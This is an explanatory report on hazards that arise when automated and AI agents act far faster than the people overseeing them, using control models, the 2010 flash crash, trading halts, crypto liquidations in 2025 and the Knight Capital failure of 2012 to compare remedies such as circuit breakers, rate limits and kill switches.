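# Hazards when AI agents and humans act at very different speeds in shared systems

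## Why a difference in speed between machines and people is a hazard

In shared systems such as stock markets, roads, computer networks and online platforms, people and automated programs each change the conditions that the other meets. The programs are usually faster, sometimes vastly so. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, a study of sub-second price swings, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) mention a trading chip that prepares a trade in 740 nanoseconds. They put the time a person needs to notice a cue and physically react at about one second. In that second, the chip could prepare some 1.35 million trades, one after another.

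The speed gap is the difference between how fast automated agents act in a system and how fast the people in it can notice, decide and act. Some of these agents are fixed programs that follow a few rules. Others are AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, and are today usually built on a language model. For both, latency is the time between an event and the agent's response.

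A speed gap need not hurt anyone. A pocket calculator is far faster than its owner, who is glad of it. The trouble takes three forms:

- In a reaction gap, harm happens before a person can respond. A payment app that acts on a single tap has moved the money before its owner sees the extra zero.
- In a review gap, machines produce more actions than people can check, so that a backlog grows. A doorbell camera that flags every passing cat may send 300 clips a day to somebody who will watch ten.
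- In a priority gap, the faster party always acts first and gains at the slower party's expense. Programs that buy up concert seats in the first second of a sale leave the fans to pay the resale price.

One system can have all three gaps, but different remedies help with each. Quicker reflexes narrow a reaction gap. They do little for a review gap, which comes from a shortage of reviewers' hours, and nothing for a priority gap unless they change who comes first, because a lead of even a microsecond is enough to secure the seat.

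### How fast people react

As one example of human speed, Johnson and colleagues write that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. The number probably comes from an experiment that the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma published in 1984. As Smith, Gobet and Lane (2009) describe it in *Checking Chess Checks with Chunks*, eight players looked at a white king and one black piece and decided whether the king was in check. Only one of them was a grandmaster, who needed about a third of the beginners' average time. The figure therefore seems to rest on one person recognising check, which is easier to see than checkmate. *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity* notes that harder judgements in chess take longer, and a trader or an engineer facing an unfamiliar screen has a harder judgement to make than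 recognising check or checkmate.

The one-second figure for noticing and acting is also a round number. Johnson and colleagues describe it in one place as the fastest that people manage in many activities, and in another as typical of an ordinary driver in ordinary conditions. People can be faster when the task is trivial and they are waiting for it. Smith and colleagues give 180 to 200 milliseconds for a simple visual reaction in students.

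People can also be much slower when they have to take over from a machine. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* tested 26 drivers, who either monitored an automated car or read a newspaper until the car signaled them to take over. They took significantly longer after reading. Digital Trends reported a median of 4.56 seconds for undistracted drivers and 6.06 seconds for distracted ones, with the slowest driver taking 25.75 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels 468 feet in 4.56 seconds. These times cover only taking the controls, not assessing the road afterward. However, the requests were not urgent, so the times probably overstate what drivers need in an emergency. MIT reported that among drivers who had just looked back at the road, younger ones detected hazards nearly twice as fast as older ones.

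This spread in human response times, from 0.2 to 25 seconds, hardly matters when a machine works in microseconds, because even the fastest response is too late. When harm unfolds over a few seconds, as on a road, the spread can determine whether a person responds in time to prevent it.

### Loss, delay and backlog

Three small models show how a speed gap turns into damage. The simplest covers harm at a steady rate r:

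loss before a stop = r × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose a faulty program sends out wrong payments worth $1,000 a second. If someone is watching the screen and stops it within one second, the loss is $1,000. If nobody is watching, and the staff take ten minutes to work out what is happening and who is allowed to switch the program off, the loss is $600,000. An automatic check that trips within ten milliseconds limits the loss to $10. The loss can be reduced only by lowering the rate of harm or shortening the time to a stop. Training people to press the button faster shortens only the smallest part of that time.

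Much of the trouble in fast systems is not steady, though. It feeds on itself, as when falling prices set off sales that push prices down further. The standard way to describe a disturbance that grows on its own while somebody corrects it late is

dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t−τ)

Here x is the size of the disturbance, a is the rate at which it grows if left alone, k is the gain (how strongly the corrector responds) and τ is the corrector's delay. The last term is the important one, because it makes the correction depend on the disturbance as it was τ seconds ago. An editorial in IEEE Control Systems Magazine (2008) gives the example of a telephone call with a lag on the line. Both speakers start, hear each other and stop, then hear silence and start again, because each is reacting sensibly to what the other was doing a moment earlier.

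The gain k therefore has a lower and an upper limit. It must exceed a, or the disturbance grows faster than the correction can reduce it. If it is too large, the correction continues after the disturbance has gone, overshoots, and sets up swings that get bigger each time. The upper limit can be found by trying a solution of the form e^(st), which gives s = a − k·e^(−sτ). On the border between swings that die out and swings that grow, s is a pure oscillation iω, and the equation splits into k·cos(ωτ) = a and k·sin(ωτ) = ω. These put the upper limit between 1/τ and 1.57/τ, and it falls towards 1/τ as a·τ rises towards 1. The two limits meet when a·τ reaches 1, and from that point on no gain gives stability.

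If a disturbance grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every half second, then a = 2 per second, and a person with a delay of one second has a·τ = 2, twice the limit. By the time the person's first correction takes effect, the disturbance is 7.4 times its original size, and every later correction is also based on information a second old. A machine with a delay of ten milliseconds has a·τ = 0.02. The disturbance grows by only two per cent before the machine's first correction takes effect, and any gain between 2 and about 156 per second will stabilise it. With a one-second delay, a person can at best control disturbances that take longer than 0.69 seconds to double. Engineers leave a larger margin. Control lectures on MIT OpenCourseWare give 1/T radians per second as the practical limit on correction speed for a loop with a delay of T seconds, and 0.6/T as a more reasonable figure.

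The growth rate in this example is close to a real one. In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture first given in 1989, the Honeywell control engineer Gunter Stein (2003) estimated that power in the Chernobyl reactor rose at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second in the last moments before the explosion of 1986. Stein likened this to balancing a ten-foot broomstick. People can balance long sticks quite easily because a hand and eye already at work on the stick respond in perhaps a fifth of a second, which keeps a·τ at about 0.4. An operator who must first notice something on a panel and think about it has a longer τ and can't keep up with the same growth rate. Human delay was only part of the problem at Chernobyl. On Stein's account, the operators had switched off circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically, and the control rods then went in at their maximum rate, which was too slow.

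Stein reasons from limited bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which a controller responds faithfully (up to about two cycles a second for a human hand), rather than from pure delay. Under a conservation law that the engineer Hendrik Bode found, feedback that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. The faster the instability grows without correction, the more amplification the designer has to accept at some frequencies. As in the delay model, the outcome depends on the ratio between how fast the instability grows and how fast the controller can respond. Stein's rule of thumb for aircraft is that the bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate.

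In the third model, actions arrive faster than people can review them, and the backlog grows by the difference between the two rates. Suppose a group of AI agents proposes 1,200 changes a day to a company's software, and five reviewers can each check 60. The backlog grows by 900 changes a day and reaches 18,000 after twenty working days. A new change at the end of the queue would then wait sixty working days for review. With ten reviewers, the backlog would still grow by 600 a day. Twenty reviewers would stop the growth but wouldn't reduce the existing backlog.

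A review backlog can increase losses if changes take effect before anyone reviews them. Those sixty days then count as time to notice in the loss formula, so the review gap becomes a very long reaction gap. If the changes wait for approval instead, they cause no harm in the meantime, but their benefits are delayed.

### Wiener's warning and its successors

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people cannot always intervene in the operation of a machine they have built. He granted that they might in principle come to understand any machine they make. But they may do so long after it has finished its task, and their criticism of it is then "ineffective until long after it is relevant".

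A second argument is that a fast machine may leave people no time to learn what they need to know to control it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot stand up because he gets no feedback about where his limbs are. A stop switch is of little use to an operator who cannot tell when to press it. The same problem can arise with a machine that is not fast in absolute terms. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In this case, the rate in the loss formula is modest, but the time to notice is half a year.

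Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose put into it is the one they really want. His evidence was thin: some fables, a few analogies, and a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and training. But the argument did not need much more, because it depends on two time scales that "do not gear together" and on little else about the machine.

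Wiener mostly had one person and one machine in mind. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, considers many machines that react to one another while people watch. Each agent's actions change what the others respond to, and these feedback loops can amplify a small disturbance. Feedback loops also drive military conflicts and ecological disasters, but Hammond and colleagues think speed distinguishes flash crashes, such as the one in US shares in May 2010. Competition pushes trading firms towards agents that act much faster than their overseers, which makes it harder for people to react when something goes wrong. Hammond and colleagues expect more instability as fast agents multiply. In the delay model, this means that interaction among machines raises *a* while the human τ stays the same.

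That is a forecast based largely on markets and theory. Research on these dynamics has mostly used small abstract games with simple learning programs, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge. In some of these games, chaotic behaviour becomes the norm as the number of players rises, but in early 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in frontier AI systems. In *A new sociology of humans and machines*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues stress that nobody can deduce the collective outcome of a mixed system from the behaviour of the people or the machines alone. An essay from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI adds that agents built on language models may respond differently to the same input on different occasions, which makes them harder to predict than older automation that follows known rules.

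### When speed prevents harm

The delay model also shows that a machine's speed can prevent harm. In the worked example, the ten-millisecond machine prevents the disaster, and slowing it to human pace would bring the disaster back. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres during the second its driver needs to reach the brake, but only 1.4 metres before an automatic brake responds in a tenth of a second. A computer infection that doubles every ten seconds grows a thousandfold in 100 seconds. A program can cut off the first infected machine at once, which an engineer woken by an alarm could not do.

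Stein's best example is the X-29, an American research plane with forward-swept wings. In some conditions it was so unstable that flying it by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick, which no pilot could do for long. With a computer making the corrections, it completed 374 test flights without incident, but it depended on that computer to stay in the air. Stein said that with a controller of this kind, "if the controller fails, you eject or you die," which is why the plane carried three digital control channels and three analogue ones in reserve.

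Whether a machine's speed is a hazard depends on whether it is causing a disturbance or correcting one, and in a market or a computer network the same program may do both within a minute. Requiring all machines to slow down would therefore also remove some protection.

### The remedies in brief

Engineers, firms and regulators have developed several ways to deal with speed gaps, and often combine them.

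- A speed governor is any rule that caps how fast or how often an agent may act, including rate limits and deliberate delays.
- A circuit breaker halts activity automatically when a measured quantity, such as a price move, crosses a set limit.
- A kill switch stops one agent, firm or class of agents at once, by hand or automatically.
- A synchronised decision cycle collects actions over a fixed interval and handles them together, so that being first within the interval brings no advantage.
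- An advance limit is a bound on size, spending or permitted actions that somebody sets beforehand and a machine enforces before each action.
- Staged release sends a change to a small part of a system first, and to the rest only after checks.
- A human in the loop is a person who must approve an action before it takes effect.

The term "circuit breaker" has more than one meaning. In a market, a circuit breaker stops trading without anyone's approval. The circuit breakers that SIPRI describes at AI laboratories call in a human when an agent crosses a threshold, so the time that person takes to decide and act still adds to the loss.

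## The flash crash of May 2010 and the use of trading halts

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At 2:42 p.m. New York time, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was 3.9 per cent below the previous day's close. Five minutes later it was 9.16 per cent below, according to a chronology by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Worries about Greek government debt had pushed prices down all day, but they can hardly explain a plunge and a rebound in the same half hour.

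The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator. It describes two crises. One was in a futures contract, whose fall ended with a five-second trading halt. The other was in individual shares, which had no common halt and reached their worst prices after the futures had begun to recover.

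### The sell order

The first crisis began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000 and traded only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Liquidity, meaning how much can be bought or sold at once without moving the price far, was already thin. Standing offers to buy had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

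At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The staff did not name the company, but Fortune's *Last week's flash crash catalyzed by one firm* (2010) had already identified it as Waddell & Reed of Kansas. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. For an earlier order of this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that order took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes this time.

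Tying sales to volume is sensible as long as high volume means that many people want to buy. It stops being sensible when traders who don't intend to keep the contracts pass them back and forth. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands m times before it reaches a lasting owner. Selling s contracts then adds m × s to the volume, and a minute later the rule requires the program to sell another 0.09 × m × s. If m is 3, each round of sales is about a quarter of the one before, so the extra selling soon becomes negligible. If m is above 11, each round is larger than the last, and the program speeds up in response to its own selling.

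The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within seconds, together with slower intermediaries. The high-frequency traders built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. From 2:41 through 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in all. The extra volume raised the original seller's target, so its program sold faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. The price fell about 3 per cent in those four minutes.

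Then, from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves, trading over 27,000 but ending up with only about 200 more than they had started with. Standing offers to buy dropped to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. The price fell another 1.7 per cent in about 15 seconds, roughly nine times as fast as in the preceding four minutes.

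During the first thirteen minutes, a person watching the price had time to stop the program, but it would sell whether or not anyone was watching. In the last 15 seconds, people were too slow to react, and almost no buyers were left by the time anyone understood what was happening.

### Why a five-second pause was enough

At 2:45:28 CME's computers stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise. CME Group, the exchange's owner, testified that the E-Mini rallied more than 40 points, or nearly 4 per cent, in three minutes. By 3:08 it was almost back to its price before the drop.

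The mechanism, called Stop Logic, guards against chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a given level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues) explains that the exchange's computer intervened if such a chain would move the E-Mini more than 6 index points, about 0.6 per cent, because there were too few other orders. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does every morning, and matched the waiting orders at a single price.

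In the delay model, the pause stopped the disturbance from growing for five seconds while the other traders' delay, which stayed the same length, ran out. The auction also put all traders on the same decision cycle, so buyers who had been unwilling to step into a falling market could place orders without the risk that the price would move against them a moment later.

Programs probably accounted for most of the response during the five-second pause. A trader already at the screen could have placed or cancelled an order in that time, but could hardly have worked out why the market was falling. The staff credit both people and programs, saying that a pause lets people reassess their strategies and lets algorithms reset their parameters. Statistics from Kirilenko and colleagues offer a little support for the idea that the algorithms adjusted. They compared second-by-second changes in the fast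 traders' holdings with price changes. While prices fell, the relationship was almost the same as on the previous three days. After the reopening, seven of the estimated coefficients differed, although the changes taken together were not statistically significant.

People contributed more in the minutes that followed, when they had time to check the data and decide that shares were cheap. The selling may also have been about to stop on its own, and nobody can rerun the crash without the pause to find out. CME had an interest in the success of its own mechanism, but its chief executive claimed only partial credit for it, according to the minutes of a joint committee meeting of the SEC and CFTC (2010).

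### The second crisis

Many of the firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell individual shares had their own circuit breakers. Their trading programs stopped when prices moved beyond set limits, so that staff could look into the cause. After the plunge in the futures, many of these programs paused at about the same time, which protected each firm but took many buyers out of the market.

The staff of these firms then had to check whether the prices were real or a data error, how much they had lost, and whether their systems could handle the load. They also had to guess whether exchanges would later cancel trades, which could leave a firm with shares it had bought but no matching sale. Some feared a catastrophe that they had not yet heard about. Several firms went back to trading by hand but could follow only some of their shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

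Sell orders kept arriving, many of them stop orders from private investors. Where no real offers to buy remained, these orders were executed at stub quotes, placeholder prices such as one cent that dealers posted only to satisfy a duty to quote. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. The exchanges cancelled all of these trades after the close, but a sale at half the earlier price still stood. More than 98 per cent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes, however, sold within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

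By about 3:00, firms had checked their data and resumed trading, and most prices were normal again. The futures market, which had a common pause, began to recover within seconds, while the stock market, where firms paused separately, took a quarter of an hour. The common pause may not fully explain this difference, because a single futures contract is much easier to restart than thousands of stocks on a dozen or so venues.

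### The seller's objection and other explanations

Waddell & Reed denied that its order had disrupted the market. In a statement that FOW printed in *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company said it was one of an estimated 250 firms trading E-Minis during the selloff. Its 75,000 contracts made up about 1 per cent of the day's 5.7 million, and the price had risen during its trade.

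The percentage is correct (1.3 per cent, to be exact), but total volume is a poor measure of the order's relative size when so much of it is the same contracts being traded repeatedly. A better comparison is with what other traders were willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined holdings of all the intermediaries they identified, fast and slow, never exceeded 6,000 contracts on that day or the three before it. From 2:32 to 2:45, some investors taking lasting positions sold over 80,000 contracts net, while others bought about 50,000. The program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales, slightly more than the gap between the two. The order was therefore large relative to what other traders would absorb, though this doesn't prove that the crash would not have happened without it, since some of the buyers came only because prices had dropped.

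The company's last point is stronger. The program had sold less than half of its order when the pause came. It then sold the remaining 40,000 contracts by about 2:51, at some 7,000 a minute, up from an average of 2,700 a minute before the pause. Buyers had returned by then, and prices rose rapidly despite the faster selling. This suggests that the order was dangerous only in a thin market, and that a rule that took account of price would probably have slowed the selling when it mattered.

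Fast traders have also taken much of the blame. In an early version of their study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse by how they responded to the selling. The abstract of the published version reports only that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell. An unchanged pattern could still have made the crash worse. The 16 accounts classed as high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any day. Such a limit goes unnoticed on an ordinary day, but on 6 May these traders reached it early and started selling as prices fell, while slower market makers kept what they had bought until after the trading pause.

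The same data show a priority gap. On the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders accounted for 34 per cent of the buying at sellers' best offers. Their share was 58 per cent in the last 100 contracts before the price moved up, when those offers were about to become too cheap. But this happened every day, and little evidence suggests that it caused the crash.

Another explanation concerns the links between markets. Some firms normally buy futures when they are cheap and sell the matching shares or funds elsewhere, which connects a large seller in Chicago to buyers in New York. Menkveld (2017) argues that this activity had weakened, so the seller met only local buyers. The evidence is that prices of the same index drifted abnormally far apart in different markets. The formal study, Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, presents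 this evidence as suggestive. However, the trading firms told SEC and CFTC staff that they were still buying futures and selling shares at the time, which is slightly at odds with this explanation. Perhaps they were doing too little of this to link the markets.

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader who worked from a London suburb. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* describes the charge that Sarao had placed large sell orders he never intended to fill, to make others believe that the price would fall. The CFTC alleged that this had directly contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing such orders, but how much of the crash they caused remains an open question.

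### The halts that followed

In 1988, after the crash of the previous October, US regulators introduced a circuit breaker for the whole stock market. Before the flash crash, it had stopped trading only once, in October 1997. In 2010 its lowest threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, and a fall of that size did not trigger a halt after 2:30 p.m. At its low, at 2:47 p.m., the Dow was down 9.16 per cent, so the breaker could not have halted trading.

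Within two weeks of the crash, the exchanges proposed pauses in the trading of single shares. The SEC's chair, Schapiro (2010), told the Senate that trading in an S&P 500 share would stop for five minutes on all markets if its price had moved by more than 10 per cent in the preceding five minutes. The rule took effect in June 2010. It was first triggered when a handful of mistaken trades made shares in the Washington Post Company appear to double in price, and trading stopped although nothing was wrong with the company. This exposed a flaw in the rule, which could pause trading only after a bad trade had taken place.

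Price bands, known as "limit up, limit down", began replacing these pauses in 2013. They forbid trades too far from the average price of the last five minutes, so a $40 share cannot trade at a penny. If offers to buy or sell stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses. Regulators also lowered the thresholds for market-wide halts and tied them to the S&P 500 instead of the Dow, which covers far fewer companies.

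| Rule | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Single-share pause, 2010 | Price moves 10% within five minutes | Trading stops for five minutes |
| Price bands, from 2013 | 5% from the five-minute average for large companies' shares, 10% for most others; wider for shares at $3 or less and at certain times of day | No trades outside the band; a five-minute pause if quotes stay at its edge for 15 seconds |
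| Market-wide levels 1 and 2, from 2013 | S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous close, before 3:25 p.m. | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide level 3, from 2013 | S&P 500 falls 20% below the previous close | Markets close for the day |

The S&P 500 was down about 8.6 per cent at its low on 6 May 2010, so the new 7 per cent threshold would have halted trading that afternoon.

### Three tests in the United States

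The flash crash had tested a halt that covered only one venue. The New York Stock Exchange had a slow mode, which it called a liquidity replenishment point. If a share moved too far too quickly, the exchange suspended automatic trading in it and gave floor traders a moment to find buyers. Other exchanges had no such mode, and SEC rules allowed them to bypass New York's quotes while it lasted. Computers therefore sent orders to venues where buyers were even scarcer. The New York exchange pointed out afterwards that it had no absurd trades to cancel. Its rivals complained that it had taken its buyers out of the market when everybody needed them. Both had a point, because a slow mode on one venue protects trades there but leaves other venues with less liquidity. The SEC and CFTC staff mention the slow mode mainly as an early sign of stress, because it had been triggered unusually often since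 about 1 p.m.

The most severe test of the price bands came on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower after a crash in Chinese shares. SEC researchers counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded products, nearly three per security. The market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered, because the S&P 500 never fell more than about 5.3 per cent.

Many of the halts hit exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. Dealers keep a fund's price in line with its contents by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, many New York shares opened late and others were halted, so dealers could not work out what a fund was worth or protect themselves if they bought it. The Wall Street Journal reported that one Vanguard fund of consumer companies fell 32 per cent while the shares inside it fell 9 per cent.

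The halts then hindered the recovery. If a fund reopened at far too low a price, its new price band was set around that price, so a quick rebound could trigger another halt. The exchanges' limits on reopening auction prices caused similar trouble when the right price was outside them. The exchanges later changed the rules so that other venues must wait for a share's home exchange to reopen it. If the auction cannot match the orders within the permitted range, the exchange now extends the halt and widens the range step by step.

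In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the market-wide breaker stopped trading for the first time since 1997. It did so on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, each time at the 7 per cent level, and losses never reached the 13 per cent level. On three of the four days the S&P 500 closed lower than where trading had stopped, including the 16th, when it finished 12 per cent down.

A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and had calmed the market without causing harm. That is plausible, but the halts offer little evidence about speed gaps, because prices fell in response to a pandemic that was closing much of the economy. Nobody expected a 15-minute pause to change that. The pauses gave people time to find cash, check their positions and return with orders. Their limited success was that the whole market stopped and restarted together,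 without the disorder of August 2015.

### China's four days and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies in Shanghai and Shenzhen, moved by 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7 per cent. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index hit both thresholds, the second about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it fell 5 per cent within the first 15 minutes and reached 7 per cent about two minutes after trading resumed, so the whole session had less than 15 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, and the index rose by about 2 per cent the next day.

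Many observers blamed the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before an approaching halt locks them in, and their selling triggers it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, formalizes this idea, with the Chinese episode as a leading example. In the paper's model, two groups of investors disagree about a share's prospects, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to hold more of the share.

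A market closure makes it riskier to hold shares bought with borrowed money. An investor with $100 of savings and $100 of debt can own $200 of shares. While the market is open, the investor can sell gradually as the price falls and stay solvent. Once it closes, the price could reopen at any level, and a fall of more than half would leave the investor owing more than the shares are worth. In the model, investors accept no risk of ruin, so the optimists must pay off all their debt by the time the market closes. The pessimists have to be willing to hold the shares the optimists sell, so the price falls to what the pessimists think they are worth.

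Everyone anticipates this, so the price is lower and more volatile even before the threshold is close, and the breaker makes the market more likely to reach the triggering price. The amplification is strongest when the pessimists own only a small share of the wealth, because the ordinary price then mainly reflects the optimists' view and has further to fall.

The argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't assume that investors panic or act foolishly. It does depend on how long they expect to be locked in. The Chinese rule was close to the worst case, since the 15-minute halt left the market two percentage points away from a closure for the day. Anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to do it at once. But the yuan also weakened that week, and investors feared that large shareholders would sell when a six-month ban on their sales expired on 8 January. The rebound after the breaker's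 removal is some evidence that the breaker contributed to the fall, but one day of trading with nervous investors isn't enough to separate these causes.

Outside China the evidence is mixed. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) studied the Taiwan exchange, where a share's price could move by at most 7 per cent a day. It found that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak. If frightened sellers caused the effect, it should have been stronger at the lower limit. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (David Abad and Roberto Pascual, 2007) found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange, where hitting a price limit triggers a five-minute auction, after which trading continues. Traders who know they can sell at a fair price in five minutes have little reason to hurry.

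The working group on March 2020 also found no significant magnet effect, but its cases were a poor test because the market had hardly any time to be drawn towards the threshold in most of them. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, including the one on 16 March, which came after one second.

In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath used Nasdaq order data to examine the single-share pauses introduced after the flash crash. Traders behaved differently when they expected a pause. The pauses tended to break price trends and make dealers revise their positions, which fits the idea that algorithms reset. The pauses could help the market find the right price, but volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices were higher afterwards.

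### A market without common halts

On Friday 10 October 2025, shortly before 5 p.m. in New York, President Donald Trump announced an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. US stock exchanges had just closed for the weekend, but crypto exchanges trade continuously and have no common circuit breaker. Bitcoin, which had traded at about $122,000 earlier that day, dropped to about $105,000, and many smaller coins fell much further. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion in positions forcibly closed within 24 hours, affecting over 1.6 million traders.

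Most of these positions were bets made with borrowed money. With a deposit of $1,000, a customer can hold $10,000 worth of a coin. A 10 per cent fall in the price uses up the deposit, so the exchange's program sells the position just before that. The sale pushes the price towards the level at which the program sells the next customer's position. This resembles the chain of stop orders that CME's pause guards against, except that the exchange itself issues the orders. It has a strong reason not to wait, because if it sells too late, the loss exceeds the customer's deposit and somebody else has to bear it.

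Some exchanges ran out of buyers and resorted to automatic deleveraging, in which a program closes some customers' profitable positions to cover other customers' losses. Many of the customers with profitable positions were dealers who had bet on a fall to offset losses on coins they owned. Closing those bets left the dealers exposed to further losses and gave them reason to stop trading. Firms in 2010 had feared a similar exposure because they did not know which trades the exchanges would cancel.

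Prices also diverged between exchanges. USDe, a token designed to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, while staying close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued customers' collateral at its own prices, so its program closed positions whose collateral was worth far more on other exchanges. The company later paid about $283 million in compensation.

Stock investors had the weekend to think about the same news. Trump softened his tone on Sunday, and on Monday the S&P 500 rose by about 1.6 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because stock investors borrow far less. A halt would not have removed the debt, and a cap on borrowing, set in advance, might have done more. But part of the damage came from prices that lasted only minutes and existed on one exchange, which a pause across all exchanges with a proper reopening is designed to prevent.

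### What a halt needs

A good trigger responds to a shortage of buyers rather than to bad news. CME's pause began because the waiting buy orders could not absorb the next sales without a large price move, regardless of what had happened earlier in the day. The 2010 Dow threshold measured the day's total fall, and the crash did not reach it. The first single-share rule reacted to any large price change, including one caused by a typing error. China's 5 per cent threshold was too easy to reach in a market that had moved by that much on several days in 2015. Setting thresholds far from everyday prices also weakens the magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before a halt.

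A halt has to cover every venue where people trade the same thing or something closely tied to it. Otherwise orders move to wherever trading continues, as they did when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in 2010. In August 2015, the rules separately halted trading in funds and in the shares they held, and each halt made it harder to price whatever was still trading. Crypto exchanges would have the most difficulty coordinating a halt because they answer to many regulators or to none. If one exchange paused alone, its customers' losses would grow while prices kept falling elsewhere.

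Halts have most often failed at reopening. An auction that gathers orders and sets one price gives slower participants a chance to take part, but only if the halt is long enough for them and the permitted price range is wide enough for orders to match. Five seconds is enough for programs that can reprice in milliseconds, but a person who must check data, call a colleague and find money needs closer to the 15 minutes of the market-wide rule. A longer halt also prevents people who need to sell from doing so, which feeds the magnet effect. Neither length helps with price swings that last under a second, because they end before a halt can begin.

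## Knight Capital's 45 minutes and automatic limits on orders

A trading halt acts on a whole market, and only after prices have moved. If one firm's software is faulty, a check inside that firm can stop the bad orders before they reach an exchange. On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had no adequate check at the last point before its orders left the firm. In about 45 minutes its software traded 397 million shares by mistake, and the firm lost over $460 million.

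The main account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### One server with old code

Knight's order router split each customer's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that determines which code the router runs.

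Over several days from 27 July, Knight's technicians copied the new code to the router's eight servers, but one technician missed a server. Nobody double-checked the work, and no written procedure required them to. The flag now started the new code on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

Power Peg used to count the shares it had traded and stop once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier step in the router's code, and nobody tested Power Peg again. If a customer wanted 500 shares and the server bought them 100 at a time, it should have stopped after five purchases, but without a working counter it would keep buying. Another part of Knight's system registered that the orders were complete, but the router never received this information.

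Knight had a warning before any of this did harm. From about 8:01 a.m., as orders for early trading came in, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so the emails came about once a minute, which one person could have handled. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The warning was missed because reading the emails was nobody's job, not because the machines were too fast or there were too few reviewers.

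After the opening, 212 parent orders set off more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 trades per order. In 37 of those stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10 per cent.

Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening but could not quickly tell where they came from. The trades ended up in an account that held unmatched positions from several sources. The monitoring screen lagged when volume was high and did not display position limits. Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They may have been reluctant to disconnect the router because doing so would also have stopped legitimate customer orders.

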